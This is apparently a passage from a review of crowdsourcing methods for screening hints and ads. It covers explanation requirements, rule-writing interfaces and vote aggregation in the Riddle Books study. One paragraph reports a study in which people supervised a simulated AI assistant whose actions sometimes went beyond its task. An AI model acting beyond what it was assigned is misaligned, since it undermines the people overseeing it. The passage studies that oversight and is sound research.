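One-sided explanation could raise precision in several ways. Having to write "the diagram has no block for the cats" may prompt a worker to reflect, look at the diagram again and find the block. A worker who is unsure may also answer "no" because it saves typing and, since every HIT pays the same, earns more per minute. Finally, careless workers who would otherwise have approved nearly everything may now refuse nearly everything, so a larger share of the approvals comes from careful workers.

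Being able to answer "no" without an explanation seems to matter, as well as reflection. The two-sided design also makes workers justify each "yes", but its precision was lower and it produced three times as many "yes" answers. However, the difference in precision could be chance, and having to explain every answer may have tired workers and made them less careful.

Reluctance to type cannot be the whole explanation either, if it affects all answers equally. If workers in the two-sided group had dropped two-thirds of their "yes" answers at random, they would have given about 11 permissions per 100 answers, close to the one-sided figure, but precision would still have been 45%. Precision rises only if workers drop wrong "yes" answers at a higher rate than correct ones. The dropped answers could be those workers felt unsure about, or those given by careless workers.

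The "yes" gold questions make the third possibility more likely, because anyone who always clicked "no" would have failed them. In the one-sided design, a worker who did this to avoid typing would be missing from the data. In the two-sided design, clicking "no" saved no typing, so the same person had no reason to prefer it and might have passed. The higher precision could then come from better selection of workers, even if no individual thought harder. Eight people gave permissions in the one-sided group and 17 in the two-sided group, which fits this explanation, but the published data do not include the size of each group.

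Experiment 3 also had no group with fake gold alone. Results for the same design varied so much between experiments that the two-sided design's 45%, compared with 30% for fake gold in Experiment 2, is little evidence that the two-sided design works better.

An experiment could separate the effect of effort from that of reflection. One group of workers would explain each "yes", and another would copy a fixed sentence of the same length. If both groups reached the same precision, the content of the explanation would not matter. A requester could also record when workers change "yes" to "no". Switching as soon as the text box appears suggests that they want to avoid typing, while switching halfway through a sentence suggests that they have noticed a mistake.

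If having to type an explanation works only because typing takes effort, many of the blocked pairs are harmless ones that no one made the effort to defend, and it would be worth showing them to someone else. Paying a bonus for every explanation would then be a mistake, because it would offset the effort that the design relies on.

### Reasons that a language model could write

Workers can now use a language model to produce an acceptable reason in seconds, which weakens the design under either explanation of why it works. A worker who pastes in a reason does not reflect on the hint, and answering "yes" takes hardly more effort than answering "no".

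Asking a model why a hint applies could do harm if the worker reads the reason. The model will often argue that the hint applies, even when the hint is wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reasons written by language models changed how plausible people considered an answer. Bad arguments from other people can also mislead workers. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument.

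Workers who also ask a model for the answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they largely followed them and felt more confident. One-sided explanation is supposed to identify careful workers, but a worker who adopts a model's answer and confidently gives a fluent reason for it looks the same as a careful one.

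Blocking copy and paste makes outsourcing more tedious, but it does not guarantee good work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled both and added several checks for bots, yet its crowd workers still agreed less with the study's human coders than language models did. Pasted text is also not always a bad sign. In the fact-checking tasks of *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), workers made slightly fewer errors on statements where the justifications contained text copied from the web page they had chosen as evidence. Workers who copied text had presumably at least opened the page.

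Workers' reasons are still worth reading. Drapeau and colleagues found that accurate workers tended to refer to the rules, while inaccurate ones wrote things like "He was president" or drew on personal experience. A requester can also ask for something harder to hand off to a model than a sentence, such as a click on the part of the diagram that the hint is about. This does not prove effort, because models can read pictures too, but most workers would find it quicker to look at the diagram than to ask a model. It would not help when a hint is right because something is missing, since there is nothing to click on.

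### Judging fast on purpose

Krishna and colleagues also prioritize precision, but they speed workers up. They argue that workers are slow on easy tasks because they fear having their work rejected. The researchers therefore tell workers that mistakes are expected, and correct those mistakes afterwards.

Workers watch a stream of 100 images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and press the space bar when they see a target, such as a dog. They react about 378 milliseconds after the image appears, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds, so the dog is usually three or four images back by the time they press the key. Because a single key press only roughly indicates which image the worker meant, the software gives each image a probability of being the target, using a bell curve centered around 400 milliseconds before the key press.

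Each worker sees the images in a different random order, which makes the correction possible. Suppose a stream contains five dogs and each key press points to a group of four images. The five groups cover 20 images, including 15 without a dog. An image without a dog has about a one-in-six chance of falling in one of those groups for one worker, but only about a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so for all five workers. Images with a dog fall in those groups much more often. The software adds up the probabilities for each image and accepts every image whose total is above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall.

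| | Normal speed | Fast stream | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: time per worker | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 10.2× |
| Images: precision / recall | 97% / 96% | 97% / 81% | |
| Topic of an article: time per worker | 14.33 s | 2 s | 10.75× |
| Topic of an article: precision / recall | 96% / 94% | 95% / 81% | |

The speed gains take into account the number of workers, which was three at normal speed, five for the image stream and two for the articles. With ten workers, the image stream also matched the recall achieved at normal speed and was still about five times faster. Workers did not report a significantly higher workload.

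*Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), which presents the method again, explains that low recall is often acceptable because there are usually plenty more unlabelled items to go through. Screening can also tolerate missing some harmless pairs, but Riddle Books is a poor fit for other reasons. Workers cannot compare a hint with a diagram in one or two tenths of a second. The method also corrects random slips, but Riddle Books workers may share a misunderstanding, which averaging over more workers would not remove.

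Workers also struggle to judge that something is absent. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to images without a dog, recall fell from 94% to 31%, and they had to slow the stream to half a second per image to raise it to 90%. A hint telling a pupil to add a block is right only if the block is missing, so a worker has to search the whole diagram to check it. Many judgements of harmlessness also require checking for absence, since a harmless picture is usually one with no blood, nudity or weapons.

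A requester could instead ask workers to react to the harmful items, but then every harmful item they miss is wrongly allowed. If 50 of 1,000 ads are harmful and recall is 81%, workers miss about ten. With ten workers and a recall of 96%, they miss two. The missed ads are likely to be unusual ones, because 72% of the images that workers missed in the original study were atypical examples of what they were looking for. A fast stream also gives workers no chance to decide whether they want to see a disturbing image.

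The method would suit a first pass over ads when the harmful feature is easy to see. For a user who has just had a stillbirth, workers could watch a stream of ads and react to any that showed baby products, and the system would block whatever they flagged. Other workers could then check the remaining ads at normal speed to catch harmful ones that don't show baby products, such as a life insurance ad addressed to new parents.

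## Having workers write rules that cover many cases

When workers judge case by case, someone has to look at every state-action pair, and Riddle Books has 54,000 of them. Mandel and colleagues therefore built a second interface, in which workers write a rule specifying the states where an action is allowed. A computer then applies the rule to every state.

### One rule per action

Each hint in Riddle Books could appear in about 540 states. At half a minute per state, a worker would need four and a half hours to check one hint in all of them. In a pilot, workers needed about five minutes to write a rule, so rules for all 100 hints would take seven to nine hours instead of 450. Writing rules saves the most time for an action that is harmless everywhere, such as an inoffensive ad, because a worker can permit it in every state with one menu choice.

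Experts have traditionally written these rules in programming languages such as LISP. Writing a rule that covers all states and actions also requires understanding the whole system, which is hard even for specialists. Mandel and colleagues simplified the task by showing workers one action and asking only about the states. They argue that someone who could never picture all the ads on a social network can still tell roughly which customers a particular ad suits. This also works well for a system that keeps gaining actions, since each new action, such as a hint, needs just one new rule.

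The alternative is to show workers one state and ask which actions are acceptable there. Mandel and colleagues consider rules per action the clear choice when there are many actions, but the choice also depends on the number of states. A streaming service with four age groups and 10,000 films would need 10,000 rules if workers wrote one for each film, but only four if they wrote one for each age group, such as "for children under seven, allow films without violence". Workers can write rules per state only if they have a list of properties that describe the actions. Film ratings provide such a list, but the hints in Riddle Books don't have one.

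### Building a sentence from menus

The hint appears at the top of the screen. Below it, the worker can open the diagram that an expert wrote the hint for, so she starts with one state where the hint is known to be harmless.

The rule begins with "The action applies to", and the worker chooses "all states", "no states" or "a state if" from a menu. The first two options finish the rule. The third opens more menus, from which the worker builds a condition such as "the larger value is a bracket". The menus follow the order of an English sentence, whereas a programmer would usually put the property first, as in isBracket(largerValue). After the worker chooses "the larger value", the next menu lists only properties that a value can have.

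When a worker presses "Show Examples", the system shows one real pupil's diagram that the rule includes and one that it excludes. If she has forgotten a condition, she may see a diagram where the hint is plainly wrong and correct the rule. She can ask for more examples, but they are more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. If a rule is wrong for half of the diagrams it includes, five random included examples have a 97% chance of showing the problem, compared with 41% if it is wrong for a tenth of them.

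Workers first do two practice questions with a "Get Help" button. The button checks, among other things, whether the worker's rule includes and excludes roughly the right number of states for the hint. Once the rule passes, the worker sees an expert's rule with an explanation and is asked to rebuild it.

Workers see no gold questions after that, because each rule takes so long to write. Instead, Mandel and colleagues discard the work of anyone whose rule excludes the known harmless state. This filter has the same weakness as gold questions whose answer is always "yes", since a worker who always chooses "all states" will pass every time. That choice is also the quickest way to finish, and it grants 540 permissions at once. Mandel and colleagues mention some basic validation before a worker can move on but do not describe it.

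One-sided explanation asks workers for a written reason only after a "yes", so permitting an action takes more work than refusing it. In the rule interface, however, the broadest permission takes less work than refusing. A requester could correct this by asking for a reason whenever a rule permits an action in more than, say, half of all states.

### Where the brackets go

Many useful rules combine several conditions with AND and OR, and their meaning then depends on the brackets. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a car that needs tires that resist hydroplaning on a wet road and studded ones on a snowy road:

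(wet AND resistant tires) OR (snowy AND studded tires)

A computer that evaluated the conditions from left to right would combine the first three and apply "AND studded tires" to all of them, so the rule would require studded tires on a wet road.

Letting people place brackets freely is not much better, because the number of possibilities grows quickly. There are five ways to bracket four conditions, 42 to bracket six and 429 to bracket eight. Research on database searches, which use the same logic, shows that people find this hard. *Think outside the search box*, a 2022 comparison of tools for building searches, notes that brackets get lost in a long line of text and that a misplaced one can change the meaning even when the syntax is correct. Even professional information specialists can struggle to write good searches of this kind, according to *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026).

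Mandel and colleagues reduce the problem to an occasional choice between two positions. After the worker has joined two conditions, the interface puts brackets around them and shows two boxes, one just inside the last closing bracket and one just outside it. She continues the rule by choosing AND or OR in one of the boxes, and the interface adds the new brackets. For the tires, the steps are:

1. The worker joins the first two conditions: (wet AND resistant tires).
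2. She chooses OR in the outer box and adds the third: ((wet AND resistant tires) OR snowy).
3. She chooses AND in the inner box and adds the fourth: ((wet AND resistant tires) OR (snowy AND studded tires)).

If she had chosen the outer box in step 3, she would have got the faulty left-to-right rule.

Choosing the wrong box can also make a rule permit something harmful. Suppose a hint tells the pupil to add a block for the animals in the story, and the worker has written "(the story is about cats OR the story is about dogs)". She wants to add "AND the animals have no block yet". This condition applies to both kinds of story if she puts it in the outer box. If she puts it in the inner box, it applies only to stories about dogs, and the rule permits the hint in every story about cats, even if the pupil has already drawn the block.

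### Why the menus can express any combination

Mandel and colleagues prove that two boxes are enough to build every rule. The basic conditions in the menus are *predicates*, statements about a state that are either true or false. A *Boolean function* of the predicates gives a "yes" or "no" for every combination of true and false predicates.

Anyone can write such a function by listing every combination for which the answer should be "yes". They join the predicates within each combination with AND, negating those that are false, and then join the combinations with OR. Logicians call this form *disjunctive normal form*. The tire rule is an example with two groups. If no combination should get a "yes", the worker can choose "no states".

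It remains to show that the boxes can produce any rule of this form. The menus offer every predicate in both its positive and its negative form, so no separate NOT is necessary. The interface brackets the first two predicates by itself, and from then on the worker needs three moves:

- To start a new group, choose OR in the outer box.
- To add a second predicate to a group, choose AND in the inner box, which puts brackets around just those two.
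- To add a third or later predicate to a group, choose AND in the outer box, which puts brackets around the existing group and the new predicate.

The proof adds one predicate at a time. At every step, a group with several predicates has exactly one closing bracket of its own after its last predicate, so the outer box lies just outside the group. The interface may bracket the groups in an odd order, but this doesn't change the meaning, because "(X OR Y) OR Z" is equivalent to "X OR (Y OR Z)".

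The proof doesn't account for rule length, which the real interface limits, and some functions require very long rules. For example, a rule that is true when an odd number of eight predicates are true needs 128 groups of eight. The proof also doesn't show that people choose the right box. Mandel and colleagues do not report how many workers combined AND with OR, or how often they got it wrong.

### Experiment 4

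In their last experiment, Mandel and colleagues spent about $109 on each design, before Amazon's fees. The case-by-case group used fake gold, the invented hint that is always wrong.

| | Rules | Case by case |
|---|---|---|
| HITs | 30 at $3.62 | 117 at $0.93 |
| Total pay | $108.60 | $108.81 |
| Time until all HITs were finished | About 22 hours | Just over 1 hour |
| Workers with permissions after filtering | 7 | 26 |
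| Permissions | 1,246 | 269 |
| Permissions checked | 102 | 98 |
| Precision | 41% | 24% |

The difference in precision was statistically significant (p = .02). If the checked permissions are typical, the rules produced about 510 correct permissions and the single judgements about 65, or roughly eight times as many for the same money. The rules also produced more wrong permissions, about 735 compared with 205, so a game that used the rules unchecked would have more bad hints to show despite their higher precision.

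Both jobs came to just under 11 hours of labour at the speeds measured in the pilots, so the amount of work does not explain the longer wait. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the case-by-case task finished sooner because it offered more HITs, allowed each worker to do five instead of three, and gave workers 20 minutes per HIT instead of 45. Workers looking for a simple task may also have avoided writing rules. A day's delay matters little for a job done before deployment.

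### How far to trust the comparison

Fake gold alone was a weak baseline for the rules. One-sided explanation had reached 87% and 73% precision in earlier experiments, about twice that of the rules, although it produced far fewer permissions. Mandel and colleagues did not run it in Experiment 4, so the result does not show that rules are more precise than the best case-by-case design.

Workers also chose their own task. The researchers had assigned workers to designs at random in the earlier experiments, but Mechanical Turk did not let a program set different pay for each worker, so they advertised the two tasks separately. People who pick a 20-minute puzzle over a five-minute one may be more patient or better at logic, and might have judged single cases better too. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it isn't necessarily bad, because a requester would prefer that people who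 can't write good rules decline the task. That is reasonable for someone who only wants good rules, but the comparison does not show whether the interface improved anyone's judgement. Case-by-case HITs of about 35 judgements would have taken as long as the rule HITs and paid the same, which would have made random assignment possible.

An even bigger problem is that seven people wrote all the rules that passed the filter. Each worker could complete at most three HITs, so these seven completed at most 21 of the 30, and at least nine HITs produced no usable permissions. The seven workers wrote at most 77 rules, so the average rule granted at least 16 permissions.

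All the permissions from one rule share its mistakes. If a worker forgets to exclude diagrams that already have a block for the cats, the rule permits the hint in every one of them. In an extreme case, two "all states" rules would supply 1,080 of the 1,246 permissions, and the measured precision would mostly reflect how widely those two hints happen to apply. (There cannot have been three, if the computer applied each rule to all 540 states.)

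As in the earlier experiments, the significance test treats every checked permission as independent, although permissions from the same worker may be correlated. If the checked permissions were spread evenly over the workers, and the correctness of any two from the same worker had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would rise from .02 to about .06. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about .11. An uneven spread, which is likely when some rules are much broader than others, would weaken the result further. The rules may well have been more precise, but seven people are too few to establish this with confidence.

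Rules performed similarly in a study where people did not choose their task. For *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience build filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples to train a classifier, by writing keyword rules, and by instructing a language model in plain language. Everyone used all three methods in random order, with 15 minutes for each. Rules had a precision 9.7 percentage points higher than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The language model was about as precise as the rules, but its recall was 23 points higher.

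These filters removed unwanted comments, so precision is the share of removals that were right, and low recall means that unwanted comments got through. For screening, the rules' low recall is more worrying than their precision, because any comment they let through counts as permitted.

The precision of the rules also fell slightly in the first five minutes and then stayed level, even though participants could see which comments their rules removed. Many found it more tiring to make existing categories more specific, and participants tended to add new ones instead. The equivalent in Riddle Books would be to add another OR, which permits more states. If workers there behave the same way, more time and examples may produce broader rules but not more accurate ones.

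### What the menus leave out

Mandel and colleagues wrote eight predicates for Riddle Books. These describe simple properties of a diagram but not details such as the exact position of a bar, so no rule can separate two diagrams that differ only in where a bar is. The theorem covers every function of the predicates, but not distinctions between states that the predicates don't capture.

The sample rule for baby products has the same limitation. It permits an ad only if the user is female and her recent posts have few sad reactions. After her stillbirth, Gillian Brockell asked why Facebook had ignored signs like these reactions. Mandel and colleagues expect the rule only to exclude the harmful cases, not to find the best customers. The system can then learn from data which of the remaining users are expecting a baby.

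But the rule would still let some harmful cases through. If a woman never posts about her loss, she gets no sad reactions, so the rule doesn't block the ads. If she does post, the ads can return once the post is no longer recent, possibly around the date when the baby was due. The rule might also block ads for strollers that a woman wants to buy, if her dog has died. Because it includes the word "female", it blocks the ads for expectant fathers too, which loses the advertiser some customers but harms nobody.

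More predicates would help, such as one for posts about a bereavement in the past year, but a designer has to think of them first. A reviewer who sees real users may notice a harm that no designer listed. They can react to it when judging a single case, but may have no way to express it in a rule.

A language model could apply rules written in ordinary English, without a list of predicates. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and compared their decisions with the researchers' own. In one set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that resembled flagged posts, the researchers judged 34.6% unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 87% of the unsafe posts, and 80% of its flags were correct. If every post it didn't flag counts as permitted, its precision in permitting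 posts was about 93%, compared with 65% if every post were permitted.

That is much better than any result from the menus, but the two are hard to compare. The models worked from a detailed policy written by professionals, and nobody has tested them on rules that crowd workers wrote in five minutes. Plain language also reintroduces ambiguity. When two models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. A rule built from menus gives the same answer every time, so an expert who finds a wrong permission can trace it to a condition and correct all the affected states at once.

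### Rules first, single judgements for the rest

Mandel and colleagues recommend using both designs. Workers first try to write a rule for each action, which quickly settles the simple ones. If no rule fits, they choose "no states", and the action goes to other workers who judge it case by case. An ad that is harmless everywhere would need one menu choice, while an ad for baby products might need thousands of individual judgements. Mandel and colleagues also suggest using individual judgements to propose improvements to a rule. They tested neither idea.

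The procedure conflicts with the paper's filter. A worker who honestly answers "No states" because no rule fits would have her work discarded, since that answer excludes the state for which the expert wrote the hint. A separate button for "I can't express this with these menus" would solve the problem and let the designer see which predicates are missing.

Single judgements could also catch bad rules. In *Augmented Understanding and Automated Adaptation of Curation Rules* (2020), rules tagged tweets by topic, and crowd workers checked 3% of the tagged items in each round for one cent each. In Riddle Books, 3% of the 1,246 permissions would be only 37, so most rules might not be checked. Checking five permissions from every rule would be safer. For 77 rules, that is at most 385 judgements, or a little over three hours of work.

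The time the combined procedure saves depends on how often workers give up on a rule, and people may often postpone a decision when doing so is easy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of emails, purchases and travel. Of these, 35 first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow it, never allow it, or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%). If workers sent the same share of hints in Riddle Books to case-by-case judgement, the work would still take about 365 of the original 450 hours.

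People who had set rules also blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task than people who approved or refused every action. Automatic permissions explain little of this difference, because a person approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead at the time. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected and less careful, but Yan did not test this, and added some participants to the rule group later without random assignment. The participants were also supervising an assistant as it worked rather than screening its actions beforehand. Still, giving the leftover cases to workers who did not help write the rules would be a sensible precaution.

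## Combining several workers' answers into one decision

A constraint needs one verdict for each pair of hint and diagram, so if several workers judge the same pair, there must be a rule for handling disagreement. The Riddle Books experiments measured how often single answers were right but did not combine them, so they do not show which method works best. Mandel and colleagues only propose taking a majority vote and treating unjudged pairs as harmful.

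They could hardly have tested this with the answers they had. The case-by-case workers in Experiment 4 answered at most 702 real questions, drawn from 54,000 pairs. If every pair was equally likely to be drawn, only about five questions would have repeated an earlier pair.

Blocking unjudged pairs is a sensible default, but a majority rule also needs a minimum number of answers. Otherwise a single "yes" counts as a majority, and one careless worker can permit a bad hint.

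### What each answer adds

Bayes' rule determines how much each answer should change the estimated probability that a pair is harmless. In an invented example, 15% of pairs are harmless, and workers say "yes" to 80% of the harmless pairs and 38% of the harmful ones. A single "yes" then has a precision of 27%, the same as in the plainest version of the Riddle Books task.

Before anyone answers, the odds that a pair is harmless are 15 to 85. A "yes" is 0.80/0.38 = 2.1 times as likely for a harmless pair as for a harmful one, so each "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.1. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.20/0.62 = 0.32. If workers make their mistakes independently of each other, the odds after several answers are

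odds = 15/85 × 2.1^(number of "yes" answers) × 0.32^(number of "no" answers)

and the probability that the pair is harmless is odds/(1 + odds). This comes to 27% after one "yes" and 62% after three. After two "yes" answers and one "no", it is only 20%. Such a pair is less likely to be harmless than one with a single "yes" and no other answers, yet a majority vote permits it.

The table applies five rules to 1,000 pairs. The last column assumes the requester stops asking once further answers cannot change the result.

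| Rule for permitting a pair | Harmless pairs permitted (of 150) | Harmful pairs permitted (of 850) | Precision | Average answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 120 | 323 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 134 | 275 | 33% | 2.4 |
| Majority of five | 141 | 241 | 37% | 4.0 |
| All of three | 77 | 47 | 62% | 1.7 |
| All of five | 49 | 7 | 88% | 1.9 |

The voting rule affects precision more than the number of voters does. Adding two voters to a majority vote of three raises precision by only four points, but requiring all three to agree raises it by 29 points. Most of the harmful pairs that a majority of three permits (228 of 275) received one "no" vote, so a unanimity rule would block them. A majority vote would need about 25 workers to match the precision of a unanimous vote of three, but it would also permit nearly every harmless pair.

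Requiring unanimity is also cheap, because most pairs are harmful and no more workers need to be asked after the first "no". Requiring five "yes" answers takes 1.9 answers per pair on average, fewer than a majority vote among three workers.

Requiring unanimity has the disadvantage of blocking many harmless pairs. Three workers who must all agree keep 51% of them, and five keep 33%. In Riddle Books, 33% would still be about 2,650 correct combinations of hint and diagram, compared with about 100 if each hint could appear only in the state an expert wrote it for.

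Improving workers' answers can help more than collecting more of them. In Experiment 3, workers who had to explain each "yes" approved 10.3% of pairs, with a precision of 73%. If 15% of pairs were harmless, these workers approved about half of the harmless pairs and 3% of the harmful ones. Requiring two independent "yes" answers from such workers would then raise precision to about 98% and keep a quarter of the harmless pairs. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 11 approvals and an assumed base rate.

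Requesters can combine rules in the same way. If three workers write a rule for the same hint, the computer can permit the hint only in states that all three rules include. A careless worker who chooses "all states" then does no damage unless the other two rules are also too broad.

### Errors that workers share

All these figures depend on workers making mistakes independently, but workers often make the same mistake for the same reason. If the instructions are unclear, many people will misread them the same way. Some harmful pairs also look harmless to most people. In CarefulCar, the driving game, 51% of one group called a doomed move safe, and adding more such people to the vote would make a wrong result slightly more likely.

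Suppose that 10% of harmful pairs fool everyone, and that workers wrongly approve 31% of the rest, independently of each other. A single worker still approves 38% of all harmful pairs, so the precision of single answers is still 27%. The results for several answers are very different:

| Harmful pairs that fool everyone | One "yes" | All of three | All of five | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
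| None | 27% | 62% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 27% | 57% | 69% | 49% |
| 10% | 27% | 42% | 36% | 16% |

Adding workers cannot remove errors that every worker makes. If approval must be unanimous, it can even lower precision, because each additional worker wrongly rejects a fifth of the remaining harmless pairs but none of the harmful pairs that fool everyone. If 10% of harmful pairs fool everyone, the pairs that ten workers approve unanimously are hardly better than pairs chosen at random. In this case, a majority vote among a very large number of workers is more precise because it keeps the harmless pairs, but its precision still cannot exceed 64%.

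Nobody has measured how many hints in Riddle Books fool everyone, and the number can't be calculated from the precision of single answers, because the "One 'yes'" column is the same in every row. To measure it, a requester has to collect several answers to the same pairs and have an expert check some of the unanimous answers.

Workers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) used simulated annotators to study agreement in marking objects in pictures. Agreement rose steeply with the first few annotators and levelled off after about six to eight. It was also higher when annotators followed the same convention. Workers who misunderstand a task in the same way are also following a shared convention, so their agreement would make them look more reliable.

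Workers who copy from language models also share errors, and using different models may not help much. In an astronomy pilot study, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and several language models label 90 items, and every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a human. This suggests that three workers using three different chatbots provide fewer than three independent opinions. It doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes, because the human annotators agreed too little with each other (0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) to provide a reliable answer key.

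Changing the question may help when adding voters doesn't. If everyone overlooks that the pupil has already drawn the block for the cats, a requester could ask some workers what the pupil should do next before showing them the hint, so that they have to study the diagram without a plausible suggestion in mind.

### Repeated labelling

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, examined when it is worth paying for another answer to a question that somebody has already answered. They start with an odd number of workers, 2N + 1, who are each right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

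q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

where i is the number of wrong answers and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose who gives them. Three workers who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 78% of the time. At 90%, the majority reaches 97%, and further votes add little. If p is below one half, voting makes the result worse: three workers at 40% give a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

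The formula measures accuracy, which counts correct refusals as well as correct permissions. In the example with 15% harmless pairs, a single worker is right about 65% of the time and a majority of three about 71%, but two-thirds of the majority's permissions are still wrong.

Sheng and colleagues also studied which items should get more labels. They used a program to flip some of the correct labels in 12 existing datasets at random, then trained classifiers on the results. Each item started with three labels, and the program added two more at a time. The simplest policy gave every item the same number of labels.

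Spending the money on items whose labels disagreed most worked at first but then fell behind the simple policy. The program kept buying labels for a small set of items with mixed labels, even after hundreds of labels had made the answer clear, and never went back to items whose few labels were unanimous but wrong.

A better score also accounts for how many labels an item has, so that a 3–0 vote leaves more doubt than a 30–0 vote. When each label had a 60% chance of being right, classifiers averaged 73.7% accuracy with equal relabelling and 76.4% with this score. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when the program also considered how unsure the classifiers were about an item.

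A screening task should collect extra answers on the pairs that every worker has approved so far, because those are about to be permitted. A pair that has received a "no" is probably harmful and can safely stay blocked.

The score worked well for ranking items, but it would also need adjusting before a requester could read it as the probability of a wrong permission. It gives three "yes" answers and no "no" answers a doubt of about 6%, because it starts without favouring either label. In the example, where only 15% of pairs are harmless, 38% of pairs with three "yes" answers are harmful.

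### Estimating each worker's error rates

A simple vote gives every worker the same weight. If three workers are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so the requester would do better to trust the best worker alone. But the best worker is hard to identify when most questions have no known answer.

Sheng and colleagues point to a method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates workers' error rates from their answers alone. It has four steps:

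1. Guess which pairs are harmless, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how often each worker said "yes" to harmless and to harmful pairs.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each pair is harmless.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose five workers, A to E, judge the same 100 pairs, and the majority approves 40 of them. Comparing each worker with the majority gives the following rates:

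| | "Yes" to the 40 approved pairs | "Yes" to the 60 rejected pairs | A "yes" multiplies the odds by | A "no" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 28 (70%) | 6 (10%) | 7 | 1/3 |
| D and E (each) | 38 (95%) | 48 (80%) | 1.19 | 1/4 |

D and E approve almost everything, so a "yes" from either of them hardly changes the odds. Two pairs that the majority approved by three votes to two can therefore have different odds of being harmless. A, D and E approved the first pair, and B and C rejected it. Its odds of being harmless are 40/60 × 7 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1.19 × 1.19 = 0.73, or a probability of 42%. A, B and D approved the second pair, and C and E rejected it. Its odds are 40/60 × 7 × 7 × 1/3 × 1.19 × 1/4 = 3.2, or a probability of 76%.

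In the next round, the method re-estimates the workers' rates, counting the first pair as 42% harmless and 58% harmful. Once the estimates stop changing, a requester who wants high precision can permit only pairs with, say, more than a 90% probability of being harmless, which neither of these pairs has reached.

The method could fail badly in Riddle Books because its first guess comes from the crowd. If two-thirds of the pairs that a majority approves are harmful, as in the earlier example, the workers who approve too much will look accurate, and the careful ones will look too strict. Repeating the steps may not correct this, particularly if many workers share a misunderstanding. The method assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it can treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

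The requester can include pairs with known answers and fix their labels from the start, so that the estimates of each worker's error rates do not depend entirely on the other workers. Some of these pairs must be harmful, because the original pairings of hint and diagram can't be used to measure how often a worker approves a bad hint.

Comparing workers also requires several of them to judge the same pairs. Mandel and colleagues drew pairs at random, so two workers would rarely have judged the same one. A requester could instead give the same batch of 30 pairs to five people. But if 15% of pairs are harmless, the batch would contain only four or five harmless ones, too few for a good estimate of how often a worker recognises them.

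### Deciding after each answer whether to ask again

A requester can decide after each answer whether to ask another person, instead of fixing the number of votes in advance. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues (2012) worked out how to do this at the lowest cost. They use a grid in which each point represents the number of "yes" and "no" answers so far. A strategy specifies, for each point, whether to pass the item, reject it or ask again.

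To find a strategy, their algorithms need the base rate, the rates at which people wrongly say "yes" and "no", the maximum number of questions per item, and the acceptable error. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because two items with the same counts of "yes" and "no" answers have the same probability of being harmless, which the odds formula gives.

In one test, 60% of items had the property that workers were checking for. Workers wrongly answered "yes" for 20% of the items without the property and "no" for 25% of the items with it. With at most 14 questions per item and an average error below 5%, the best strategy of the type searched needed about 3.85 questions per item. That is 31% fewer than the roughly 5.6 needed by a simpler kind of rule, which stops once either the "yes" or the "no" answers reach a fixed number. Two quicker search methods found strategies that needed 3.9 and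 4 questions, so a requester can save most of the money without finding the best strategy.

These results are calculations from assumed error rates, and no workers took part. Parameswaran and colleagues also assume that all workers are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

Low average error is the wrong target for screening because it counts blocking a harmless pair as just as bad as permitting a harmful one. If 15% of pairs are harmless, a strategy that blocks everything without asking any workers has an average error of only 15%. For cases where mistakes would be disastrous, Parameswaran and colleagues offer a stricter requirement that limits the error at every point where the strategy can stop.

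A requester could apply that limit to permissions alone. In the example, suppose every permission must be at least 90% likely to be correct. The requester can then permit a pair after six "yes" answers and no "no", or after seven "yes" answers and one "no". If the requester gives up on a pair at the second "no", this strategy has a precision of 93% and keeps 51% of the harmless pairs. Requiring three unanimous workers keeps the same share, but with a precision of 62%. The strategy takes 3.6 answers per pair on average, about twice as many as either unanimous rule.

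Asking workers one after another takes longer than asking them all at once, but the bigger problem is getting accurate inputs, such as the base rate of harmless pairs. Mandel and colleagues don't report this rate, and if it were 5% instead of 15%, a pair that received six "yes" answers would be only 82% likely to be harmless. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest estimating the base rate from a small sample.

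Computing time can also be a problem. According to a 2014 seminar abstract from LRI, a French computer science laboratory, the CrowdScreen algorithms don't scale to tasks that demand high accuracy from error-prone workers. Riddle Books fits that description well. The version with a limit at every stopping point mostly avoids this problem because it calculates only one probability for each point on the grid.

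### How many raters, and how many items?

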